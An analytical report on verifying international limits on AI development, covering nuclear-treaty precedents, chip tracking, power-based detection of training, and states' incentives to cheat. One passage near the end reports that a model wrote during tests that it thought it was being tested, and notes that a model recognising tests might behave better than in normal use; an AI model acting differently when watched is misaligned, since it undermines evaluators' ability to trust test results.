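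The superpowers' agreement was probably more important than either. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed on most things in the 1960s, but neither wanted West Germany or a dozen other countries to have the bomb. They drafted much of the NPT together and pressed their allies to sign. They also agreed on inspecting chemical weapons as the Cold War ended. They never agreed on inspections for biological weapons, and there are still no inspectors. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025), a review of 43 studies, reports a related argument that the NPT became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other. The Baruch Plan had failed while only the United States had the bomb.

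It also helped that the nuclear-armed states exempted themselves from the inspections they designed for others, which made the NPT easier for them to accept. The IAEA has never had to enforce a limit on the American or Chinese arsenal. This exemption is the least useful part of the precedent for AI, because an agency would most need to inspect the countries with the most advanced projects.

The better precedents for inspecting great powers are the OPCW's work in Russia and the United States, and the nuclear arms treaties between those two countries. Under the first START treaty, each country stationed inspectors around the clock outside certain of the other's missile plants, where they could check any vehicle large enough to carry a missile. Both great powers therefore accepted intrusive inspection without an exemption, but they did so while cutting weapons they could spare. Russia later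 stopped the inspections under New START when relations collapsed.

Comparing three treaties can't prove which condition mattered most, since they differ in so many ways. But superpower agreement is the one condition that was present in both cases with inspectors and missing in the case without.

### The argument over an IAEA for AI

OpenAI's founders revived the comparison with the IAEA in May 2023, and nuclear specialists soon objected. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that states act together only once they agree that a threat is credible and can say what it is. Everyone knew what a nuclear bomb could do, but nobody had yet established how an AI might destroy the world.

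Afina and Lewis made the same point. They also argued that nuclear inspectors can detect tiny traces of nuclear material, but AI is software that anyone can copy, so similar safeguards "would therefore not work". They preferred a body like the UN's climate panel, along with an approval process for new products like the one drug regulators use. The UN has since created a panel similar to the one they wanted.

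*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* answers these critics. It accepts that a finished model is intangible but argues that inspectors could monitor training, which takes huge amounts of equipment and electricity, much as they monitor enrichment. It expects independent tests of new models to supply the evidence needed for agreement about risk. It also rejects the claim that the IAEA has failed, noting that the agency's safeguards began with small reactors and grew.

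The answer about training is a good one, but it leaves open the technical question of whether inspectors could tell a forbidden training run from an ordinary one. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) warns that an agency without an equivalent of physical measurement would copy the IAEA's structure but not what makes its findings reliable. Chips are also not much like uranium once training is over, because a stolen model, unlike a bomb that can explode only once, can run in any number of places.

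Stewart's objection is weaker than it was in 2023, because AI agents have since broken into real organisations' systems. But the United States and China still haven't agreed on which risks would justify a limit, and more test results may not settle their disagreement, which is partly about who is ahead.

Hatz defends the comparison more modestly. She finds that researchers often use nuclear history to learn what would not work, or to show that leaders once took very ambitious ideas seriously, and that neither use requires AI to resemble uranium. This is right, but it gives little support to anyone hoping to reuse the agency's charter for AI with only minor changes.

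The IAEA also developed slowly, which is a problem for those who admire it as a model. It was founded twelve years after Hiroshima, and another forty years passed before the Additional Protocol gave inspectors wider powers to look for hidden nuclear work. States could start an AI agency with limited powers and strengthen it after its first embarrassing failure, as they did with the IAEA after it missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. That plan is sensible if the first failure can be corrected in time, as it was in Iraq, where inspectors dismantled the programme before it had produced a bomb.

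## Could inspectors check limits on AI?

Inspectors could probably check a limit on the largest training runs today, provided governments let them into data centres and sometimes let them read code. These runs need tens of thousands of chips, which inspectors can count. Inspectors could not reliably check limits on small projects, on how a model behaves, or on copies of finished models, which are files.

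Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, is more pessimistic. He told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that a comprehensive ban would be practically impossible to verify, because advanced projects may be secret, AI has so many users, and the same technology has civilian and military uses. He is probably right about a comprehensive ban, but most proposals would limit only a few very large projects.

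### How AI compares with nuclear material

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. The comparison works fairly well for chips and badly for finished models:

| Feature | Nuclear material | AI chips | Finished models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Few countries can make plutonium or highly enriched uranium | About 20 million frontier chips exist, but very few companies can make more | Not scarce once someone releases or steals the file |
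| Visibility | Radioactive, with traces that inspectors can find on a swab | Not radioactive, but large clusters need a lot of power and cooling | No physical trace |
| Copying | Impossible | Impossible | Easy and nearly free |
| Ownership | Governments and closely regulated companies | Mostly private companies, which often rent them out | Developers, and anyone who downloads an open model |
| Civilian use | Electricity, medicine and research | Almost every use of AI | Almost every use of AI |

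Making frontier chips may be even harder than making bomb material. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. Three companies make the fast memory that the chips need. A secret factory for frontier chips is therefore very unlikely in the next few years.

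Private ownership complicates inspection. A government that joined an AI treaty would have to pass laws making companies open their data centres to inspectors, and those companies may rent their chips to thousands of customers who have their own secrets.

The civilian uses of AI chips are a bigger problem for inspectors. Centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material if they run for longer, but inspectors can measure how enriched a uranium sample is. A chip that trained a banned model last month looks the same as one that ran a shopping chatbot, unless it kept a record.

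Experts have no agreed way to measure whether an AI system will behave dangerously, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes. That is a strong reason to limit something inspectors can count instead.

### From a ceiling to a number of chips

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for checking compliance with international limits on AI, and all eight rely on controlling chips. One argument in Hatz's review is that checking AI might be no harder than checking nuclear weapons if inspectors focus on hardware.

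Suppose a treaty bans training runs of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP or more. A chip with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly that of an Nvidia H100, might average 40 per cent of that speed, or 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. In 100 days it would do about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations, so completing the smallest banned run in that time would take about 145,000 chips. At roughly one kilowatt per chip, they would draw 145 megawatts (MW).

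If better methods cut the compute needed for the same result to a third every year, then after two years a developer could get that result with a ninth of the compute, or about 16,000 chips running for 100 days.

Only four of the eight proposals name a ceiling on training compute, and their ceilings range from 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty to 10²⁷ in two others. The choice makes a huge difference to what inspectors have to find:

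| Ceiling on a training run | Chips needed for 100 days | Power | Would satellites find the site if nobody hid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 0.3 MW | Very unlikely |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 3 MW | Unlikely |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 145,000 | 145 MW | Almost certainly |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | 290 MW | Almost certainly |

A low ceiling on training compute prevents a larger number of dangerous projects but is much harder to check. MIRI's draft partly addresses this by requiring monitoring of even very small clusters, so that inspectors don't have to search for each forbidden run. They would still have to find undeclared clusters.

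### Finding the chips

Each government would first declare its data centres and register the chips in them by serial number. Inspectors would then visit to check whether a random sample of the chips was there. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey for MIRI, estimated that the register and visits could be ready in less than a year. After the visits, cameras and checks at the gates could show whether chips had left.

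New chips are easier to track than old ones, because inspectors could follow them from fewer than twenty factories. For existing chips, Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could identify most of the rest but would leave around a million unaccounted for. The 145,000 chips in the example are about a seventh of that million.

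Satellites can help find undeclared data centres. One with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* points out that its power lines and cooling equipment are visible from space. A site with 10,000 chips, which uses about 10 MW, needs large cooling equipment that looks odd on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit inside a 12-metre container.

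Koopmanschap and Barten cite a study in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. This is only one study, and intelligence agencies may do better, but the study did not involve deliberate concealment. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 chips would be difficult but that nobody could rule it out completely.

Electricity records are another independent source that inspectors could use to find data centres. Most offices use less power at night, while a data centre's demand stays high. Demand also stays high at smelters and at cryptocurrency mines, of which the United States alone has at least 137, some of them enormous. Inspectors can therefore use power records to choose which sites to check, but not to confirm what a site is used for.

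Whistleblowers may be the best source of information about hidden sites. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists five methods that don't need the suspected country's permission: whistleblowers, satellites, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. It cites an American programme that pays people who report securities fraud 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. Three whistleblowers shared $83 million after reporting the bank Merrill Lynch. An AI programme could offer similar sums, though an engineer in an authoritarian country would also need a safe way to leave.

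### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they need to know whether its chips are training a forbidden model. The simplest method is to go in and read the code. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as usable now, but notes that it is labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. Developers would also strongly object, because their code and models are among their most valuable secrets. Most newer methods are designed to detect violations while revealing less about the developer.

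Inspectors might also be able to tell what chips are doing from the pattern of their electricity use. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), training keeps thousands of chips near full power for days or months, while the load from answering customers varies unpredictably. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) recorded the power use of an Nvidia H200 chip during training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work. The dataset has 930 genuine five-second recordings and 680 in which the work was disguised. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tries to detect training from readings that chips already produce, including when the operator tries to deceive the classifier.

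Training is harder to detect in a real data centre than on a test chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a single meter that measures the combined power use of one large training run and many smaller ones, which produce similar patterns. Scher and Thiergart also warn that a rich state could probably afford to disguise training as something else. They think the method would be more reliable if inspectors first watched approved work with access to the code, then used its power pattern as a baseline.

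Another approach would have the chips keep records. In the design by Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a check would run as follows:

1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software saves a snapshot of the part of the model in its memory, and stores a digital fingerprint of the snapshot.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of the training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
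3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check them for tampering and read the fingerprints.
4. The developer shows which training run produced each snapshot, and a secure test confirms that the transcript is genuine.
5. The inspectors check whether that run broke a rule.

With random sampling, inspectors could detect large violations with few checks. If 145,000 of a country's million chips took part in a banned run, 20 random checks would have about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only 16,000 took part, inspectors would need 186 checks for a 95 per cent chance.

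Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could catch training runs of around 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. He assumed ten million chips, and about twice as many now exist, so the figure would now be nearer 460. Catching runs fifty times larger would take only a handful of inspectors. Staffing is therefore a smaller problem than the chips, because many existing ones lack the security features his design needs.

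### Proving that a declared run was the real one

A developer could hand over a false transcript of a training run, so inspectors need a way to test it. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, but they can repeat small parts. In *SciCheck* (2026), a system for scientists who check one another's training runs, the developer divides the run into segments and records the model's state at the start and end of each. It then publishes a fingerprint of these records, which stops it from changing them later. The segments that the verifier will re-run are drawn at random only after the fingerprint is published.

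If the developer had faked a tenth of the segments, 30 random checks would have a better than 95 per cent chance of catching at least one fake. The results never match perfectly, because chips round numbers in slightly different ways, so *OVIG* (2026) uses experiments to set how much difference to tolerate. It also notes that cryptographic proofs could confirm a run without revealing the model, but still require too much computation for routine use on large models.

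A developer could supply a genuine transcript and leave out other work its chips did. To check for this, inspectors need compute accounting, which means adding up everything the chips verifiably did and seeing whether enough time is left for a violation. A data centre with 250,000 chips has 25 million chip-days in 100 days. The banned run in the example takes 14.5 million of them, so inspectors can rule it out once they have verified more than 42 per cent of the chips' time. Two years later, the same result takes 1.6 million chip-days, so inspectors must verify almost 94 per cent of the time.

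Checking a limit on computation would require very accurate accounts. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a developer that declares 10²⁵ operations may have done 1.5 × 10²⁵. A dishonest developer could claim more repetition than there was to hide other computation.

Scher and Thiergart prefer a simpler physical restriction for the near term. Inspectors would connect chips in groups of perhaps 128, with fast links inside each group and slow links to everything else. The groups could still run models that answer questions in text, but they could not easily train a huge model together, because training requires the chips to exchange large updates. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. The restriction would hamper some legitimate work with images and video, and better ways of training over slow links could make it ineffective.

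### How ready the methods are

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Any complete layer could in principle verify compliance by itself. The three that rely on people could start soon, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could still get around the technical ones until much more research is done.

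In the table, "exists" means people already use the method for some purpose, "prototype" means researchers have built or tested a version, and "idea" means the method is still mostly a design.

| Method | What it could show | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and counts | Where declared chips are | Exists, but no international register does |
| Tracking from the factory | Where new chips go | Exists for medicines, idea for an AI treaty |
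| Satellite images | Undeclared sites above about 10 MW | Exists |
| Electricity records | Buildings with unusually high, steady demand | Exists |
| On-site inspection | Numbers of chips, and their use if inspectors can read code | Exists |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Hidden sites and false declarations | Exists, with uncertain reliability |
| Location checks from signal delays | Roughly where a chip is | Early prototype |
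| Power patterns and chip readings | Whether chips are training a model | Prototype |
| Re-running segments | Whether a declared run is genuine | Prototype |
| Cryptographic proofs | The same, without revealing the model | Prototype, too costly at scale |
| Compute accounting | Whether enough chip time is left for a violation | Idea, depends on the other methods |
| Slow links between groups of chips | That the groups can't train one large model | Idea, mostly with existing equipment |
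| Snapshots on chips | Which run a chip took part in | Idea |
| Secure processors beside chips | What each chip is doing | Idea |

The secure processors would sit in a sealed box with each AI chip or server and watch or restrict its work. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that developing them would take two to five years. Each government would also have to believe that the other hadn't secretly built in a way to bypass them. To avoid that problem, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic where a cluster connects to the outside world.

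Progress on verification methods has been uneven. Scher and Thiergart expected that using signal delays to check where chips are would take two to four years to develop. Almost two years later, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) still called this method "novel", but considered video inspections of data centres relatively established. The paper suggests using export controls to test methods that a treaty might later need. The American rule of November 2026 on chips in foreign data centres is a good opportunity to do this, because the United States now has to find out who is using those chips.

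### Falling compute needs and gains after training

The threefold yearly improvement in the example may be too cautious. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the threefold rate, the banned run would drop below 10,000 chips, where satellites start to miss sites, in about two years and five months. At the sixtyfold rate, that would take about eight months, and after two years a developer would need only 40 chips. If a single consumer chip were ever enough, limits on compute would be close to useless.

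There are two decent replies. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) suggests that restricting compute may also slow the improvement in methods, because researchers need compute to find better ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that some of the most important methods help much more at large scale. Frontier developers have become tens of thousands of times more efficient, while small developers have gained far less. A secret project with a few hundred chips might therefore benefit less than the averages imply.

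Neither reply makes a fixed ceiling safe for long, so a compute limit is best seen as a way to gain some years. Laboratories could still run many large experiments below a ceiling of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Governments would have to keep lowering the ceiling, and each cut would bring it closer to the size of runs that inspectors struggle to detect.

Developers can also improve a model after its main training run, by training it further or letting it compute for longer before it answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the existing compute thresholds it reviewed attaches any obligation to inference, which is the running of a trained model. MIRI's draft limits further training, but 29 chips could reach that limit in 100 days. Inspectors might track such training inside monitored data centres but would have little hope of finding it elsewhere. Serving a model to millions of people takes thousands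 of chips, so inspectors could monitor that more easily than a single copy used for an attack.

Copied models are an even harder problem for inspectors. Shavit acknowledges that nobody could detect the copying, and that the copies could run on consumer chips. Better security can make theft less likely, and a ceiling can leave fewer dangerous models to steal. But no inspector can confirm that every copy of a model is gone, whereas the IAEA could check that South Africa had accounted for its uranium.

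### Secrets, military sites and tests

Inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance may also reveal military secrets. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think this is a main reason arms control is so rare. Agreements are most likely to succeed when inspectors can easily tell a weapon from other equipment and the weapon is separate from the rest of a country's forces. Most AI meets neither condition. *The Manhattan Trap* is more hopeful about the biggest training projects, because governments could keep them away from the computers their armies use.

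Engineers can also limit what inspectors learn. A neutral data centre could repeat part of a training run and report only whether it matched the declaration, and a country could send sampled chips to a neutral site instead of letting foreign inspectors in. But both governments would have to trust the neutral facility completely, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Military sites need their own rule, since a treaty that exempted them would exempt any project a government moved to one. One compromise would cap the number of chips at each base and let inspectors count what goes in and out, as American and Soviet inspectors did outside missile plants. With 10,000 chips, a base would need about four years for the banned run in the example. Two years of threefold improvements each year would cut this to about 160 days, so the cap would have to fall over time. Inspectors would also have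 to add up the chips at different sites, because developers are getting better at training one model in several places.

Inspectors would need tests to check limits on what a model can do, as opposed to limits on how much compute went into it. Scher and Thiergart say the science of testing is still at an early stage, and that it is hard to know what to test or how to bring out everything a model can do. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during tests that it thought it was being tested. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in normal use, which would make a good result less reliable.

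Secure hardware could at least confirm that inspectors were testing the same model that the developer was using. It can't show whether the model behaves the same way after the tests. A ceiling on compute avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the model's behaviour, but it also forbids some large models that would have been harmless.

### What an agreement could cover today

An agreement signed now could rely entirely on existing technology. It could require governments to declare every data centre with more than about 10,000 frontier chips, register those chips and let inspectors count them at short notice. Chipmakers could report where each new chip went. Satellites, electricity records and whistleblowers would provide some evidence about whether the declarations were complete.

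The same agreement could ban training runs of around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Until the newer methods are ready, either inspectors would need intrusive access, including to code, to check the ban, or data centres would have to accept slow links between groups of chips. If inspectors still couldn't tell what some chips were doing, they could insist that those chips be switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort, but it would be very expensive for a company with customers.

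Inspectors could check a ban on training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP only at declared sites, and they would be much less confident about hidden ones. No agreement today could reliably cover further training on a few dozen chips, private use of copied models or a promise that a model will behave safely.

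## Would the United States and China consent, and could others act without them?

The United States and China are unlikely to accept a ceiling on frontier training while either thinks it could win a lasting advantage without one. They might accept something weaker, such as a duty to warn each other of very large training runs. Other countries can't force them to accept a ceiling, but they control some things that American and Chinese developers need. They could also build much of what an agreement would need before either the United States or China signs one.

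### When cheating pays

Suppose two states have agreed on a ceiling. For each state, keeping the agreement is worth 3, cheating undetected is worth 5, and cheating and getting caught is worth 0. If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating is worth (1 − *p*) × 5 on average. That is less than 3 when *p* is above 40 per cent, so inspectors who caught half of all cheats would be enough to deter cheating.

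Now suppose a state expects the winner of the race to dominate everyone else, and values winning at 30. Cheating is then worth (1 − *p*) × 30, and the chance of detection has to exceed 90 per cent to deter it.

The sum changes again if the state thinks that winning could mean losing control of the AI. Say it counts that disaster as −100 and gives it a probability of *q*. Successful cheating is then worth 30 × (1 − *q*) − 100 × *q*:

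| Chance that the winner loses control | Value of cheating without detection | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 90% |
| 10% | 17 | 82% |
| 20% | 4 | 25% |
| 21% | 2.7 | None |

A state that put the risk of loss of control at 21 per cent would keep the agreement even with no inspectors. Convincing evidence about that risk could therefore strengthen an agreement more than better inspection would, but it has to convince both governments. If Washington put the risk at 25 per cent and Beijing put it at 5 per cent, inspectors would still need about an 87 per cent chance of catching a Chinese violation.

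These sums leave out a lot. Getting caught is worth 0 only if somebody imposes a penalty. If the agreement ends and both states go back to racing, which might be worth 1.5, the 90 per cent figure rises to 95. The sums also assume that the other state is complying and that inspectors catch a cheat before the forbidden model is finished.

Inspectors are more likely to notice a secret project the longer it takes, though. If they have a 20 per cent chance of noticing it each month, they have a 93 per cent chance over a year but only 49 per cent over three months. A project that needs a year of construction is therefore much easier to deter than one that can start tomorrow in an existing data centre.

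### Why a state might refuse to sign

A state also has to want the agreement. Inspections can expose military secrets, and Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this risk explains the shortage of arms agreements better than fear of cheating does. Sometimes any inspection thorough enough to detect cheating would also reveal enough to weaken the inspected state.

Suppose an agreement is worth 3 to China and racing is worth 1.5. If inspections would expose weak points in its data centres, and China counts that as a loss of 2, the agreement is worth only 1. China would then refuse to sign, even if the inspectors were very good at catching cheats.

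Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three different periods. Iraq obstructed inspectors after the Gulf War even though it had nothing to hide, because it thought the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared Germany. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside.

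*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that better technology doesn't necessarily solve this. A log of what a data centre's chips are doing might confirm that nobody is training a forbidden model, but it might also show how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power in a war.

The two sides also have to agree on how much doubt about compliance to accept. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. They had other disagreements, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the hardest to tell from earthquakes. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that neither number came from a seismologist. Both were political judgements. Opponents of an AI agreement could similarly treat every imaginable way of cheating as a reason to reject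 it.

Daley also explains why the leading state is the hardest to recruit. If the United States expected a lasting lead worth 6, it would have no reason to accept an agreement worth 3. The Trump administration talks about AI in roughly these terms. China has more to gain from slowing the leader down, but it has never proposed allowing foreign inspectors into its own laboratories.

Daley therefore considers a weaker bargain. Each country would declare any training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it, but neither would have to stop. This could appeal to both if neither was sure a lead would last, because each would have less reason to fear a surprise. It would not prevent anyone from building a dangerous model, but it would give the other government time to object.

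### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The United States once offered to hand over a decisive weapon. In March 1946, consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer proposed that a UN agency should control the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant, because they thought inspection alone would fail. The agency would spread its plants among several countries so that no state would hold them all if the agency collapsed.

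The financier Bernard Baruch, whom President Truman had appointed to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, turned this into the Baruch Plan and presented it that June. In December, ten members voted for it, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was widely understood as a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, find so many reasons for the Baruch Plan's failure that fixing one or two would probably not have saved it. The order of the steps was especially bad for the Soviet Union. The plan began with a survey of Soviet resources and left American disarmament until the end, so the United States could have learned the Soviet Union's secrets, then withdrawn and kept its bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its secrecy about its research and its uranium, and that the United States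 wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

The Soviet counterproposal was just as one-sided. It would have required the United States to destroy its bombs within three months and left each country to punish its own violators.

Baruch also insisted on removing the Security Council veto from atomic matters. His critics replied that this hardly mattered, because the only serious penalty for a great power that broke the treaty was war, and the veto would not stop other countries from fighting one. People designing an AI agency could make the same mistake by spending years on its voting rules without asking who would act on its decisions.

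Neither government wanted the deal enough anyway. Some American officials called the bomb "the winning weapon", and many expected to have it to themselves for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and good uranium to catch up soon, but it tested a bomb in August 1949. Stalin was set on having his own bomb and opposed foreign inspections. Andrei Gromyko, who had presented the Soviet counterproposal, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb.

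AI has a similar problem with the order of steps. A register of chips would show Washington how many restricted chips China had obtained, and so how well American export controls were working. China would probably learn less from the American register, because American companies advertise their largest data centres. Both countries would have to disclose their chips at the same time, and China would probably want something extra, such as looser export controls. Beijing could also see a ceiling as a way to preserve the American lead. Hatz cites research concluding that Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan for much the same reason.

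Some differences are more encouraging. China already has capable AI developers, whereas the Soviet Union had no bomb in 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe also think that today's great powers have less sharply opposed interests and know more about each other. But extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack. Nobody knows of a similar point where a better AI model stops being useful, so the benefit of cheating could keep growing.

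### Three arrangements that worked

Governments have sometimes acted much faster. Arab oil producers cut their output in October 1973 and stopped selling oil to the United States. By November 1974, sixteen oil-importing countries had signed an agreement to create the International Energy Agency (IEA). Members had to keep emergency stocks, and to share oil if supplies fell by 7 per cent or more. The agency's staff decided whether supplies had fallen that far, and sharing would then go ahead unless a large majority of members voted to stop it, so no single government could block it.

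The International Energy Agency brought together countries that had suffered the same oil shock. It didn't try to regulate the oil producers. The closest AI equivalent would be a group of countries that warned each other about incidents and helped each other recover from attacks. Such a group could start without the United States or China, but it wouldn't limit what American or Chinese laboratories built.

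The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force without a treaty. In June 2000 the task force published a blacklist of 15 countries and territories that were doing too little about money laundering, including Russia, Israel and the Cayman Islands. Pressure from wary banks led most of them to change their laws within a few years, and by October 2006 the list was empty. It is less clear how much money laundering this prevented, because a government can pass a law without enforcing it. The list was effective largely because banks need access to dollars and because the United States supported the list.

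The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that didn't join, so a country that refused would lose suppliers and customers. Poorer members got ten extra years to comply and, after 1990, help from a fund. China and India joined once governments had agreed to create the fund. But the protocol could take effect only after at least eleven states, with two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it, so the largest users had to agree first. Their agreement was easier to get because chemical companies were developing substitutes.

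| Arrangement | What helped it | Does AI have it? |
|---|---|---|
| International Energy Agency | A shock that hurt all its members | Only partly, because the AI incidents of 2026 alarmed governments but did little damage |
| Financial Action Task Force | Every bank's need for dollars, and American support | Chips are a similar bottleneck, but the United States controls much of the supply and opposes a global regulator |
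| Montreal Protocol | Trade restrictions, aid and substitutes | Governments could offer aid and restrict trade, but nobody has a safe substitute for a more capable model |

The United States supported all three, and none required it to give up anything it thought might decide who dominated the world. They are good precedents for organising willing countries and pressuring weaker ones, but much less useful as precedents for restraining a superpower.

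### What a coalition could do alone

Other countries can already outvote the United States on AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the UN AI Panel by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Donmez (2026) reports in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* that Annalena Baerbock, then the Assembly's president, said in July that governments didn't have to wait for all 193 members before protecting children from AI. But appointing a panel places no burden on American developers, and a coalition that wanted to change what they do would need something they value.

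Access to customers is the most obvious source of pressure. The EU can already shut a developer out of its market, and other countries could adopt the same rules. Suppose losing those customers lowers the payoff from being caught cheating from 0 to −1. If the prize is 5, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating falls from 40 to 33 per cent. If the prize is 30, it falls only from 90 to 87 per cent. The threat might change the behaviour of a company that wants to make money, but it would hardly affect a government that expects to dominate the world.

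Washington would also retaliate. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. The United States can also cut off foreign users of American AI. According to Biometric Update, a government directive in June 2026 required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone for 18 days. A hospital in Madrid or Toronto that relied on them would have had no say. However, the directive also led an American company to cut off its American customers, so Washington could not use this power freely.

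Chip-making equipment looks like a stronger source of leverage. All makers of the most advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, which use mirrors from the German company Zeiss. If the Dutch and German governments stopped deliveries and repairs, the supply of new American-designed chips would eventually fall. But the chips already in data centres would keep working. The United States could also stop ASML's production in return, because the machines contain important American parts, and the Netherlands and Germany rely on the United States for their defence.

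The same leverage would be weaker against China, which already cannot buy ASML's best machines. China can also retaliate. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, carmakers warned that they would run out of basic chips, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. A Chinese ban on rare earth exports would do much more damage.

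Countries that host data centres have more limited power. Norway and the United Arab Emirates, which both signed the Call for Control, could each require large data centres on their territory to register chips and admit inspectors. The United States could respond by refusing export licences for the chips, and a developer could move its training runs to Texas. The host countries therefore couldn't control much frontier training, but their data centres would be useful places to test whether inspections work.

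Testing models may be the coalition's best opportunity. Xinhua quotes Emmanuel Macron as telling the General Assembly in September that countries must "build the capacity to audit these models" instead of depending on a few private companies. Developers can refuse to provide access, but if twenty countries accepted one another's tests, developers would have a good reason to cooperate because they could pass one test instead of twenty.

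The nuclear test ban is a precedent for starting with the technical work. Sweden, which had no nuclear weapons, proposed an international group of scientists that began work in 1976. They spent two decades developing and trying out ways to detect explosions, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 used many of their ideas. The treaty has never come into force, partly because the United States and China haven't ratified it. Even so, its monitoring stations detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. A coalition could do similar work on AI, though Daley warns that it can't take two decades.

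### Decisions to watch

The General Assembly's informal meeting on 15 December 2026 will not create any obligations, but it may show how many governments want to negotiate the convention on AI safeguards that Singapore has proposed. Singapore's foreign minister pointed to the International Telecommunication Union for technical standards and the IAEA for verification. Biometric Update reports that by 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration asking the Assembly to start negotiations. A resolution to start them would be real progress, particularly if it mentioned verification.

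A broad majority in the UN General Assembly is not certain. In November the Assembly's economic committee approved a Russian resolution against letting a few companies and states monopolise AI, by 79 votes to 57 with 42 abstentions, according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026). In 2024, 140 countries supported a Chinese resolution on AI cooperation. Some governments probably opposed the Russian resolution more because Russia proposed it than because of what it said.

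The UN also needs a new Secretary-General by 1 January 2027. Arab News' *UN still hasn’t agreed on its next secretary-general* reports that the Security Council's tenth straw poll, on 30 November, again failed to produce a winner:

| Candidate | Encourage | Discourage | Permanent members discouraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan (Costa Rica) | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh (United Arab Emirates) | 8 | 5 | 1 |
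| Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett (Guyana) | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi (Argentina) | 7 | 8 | 3 |

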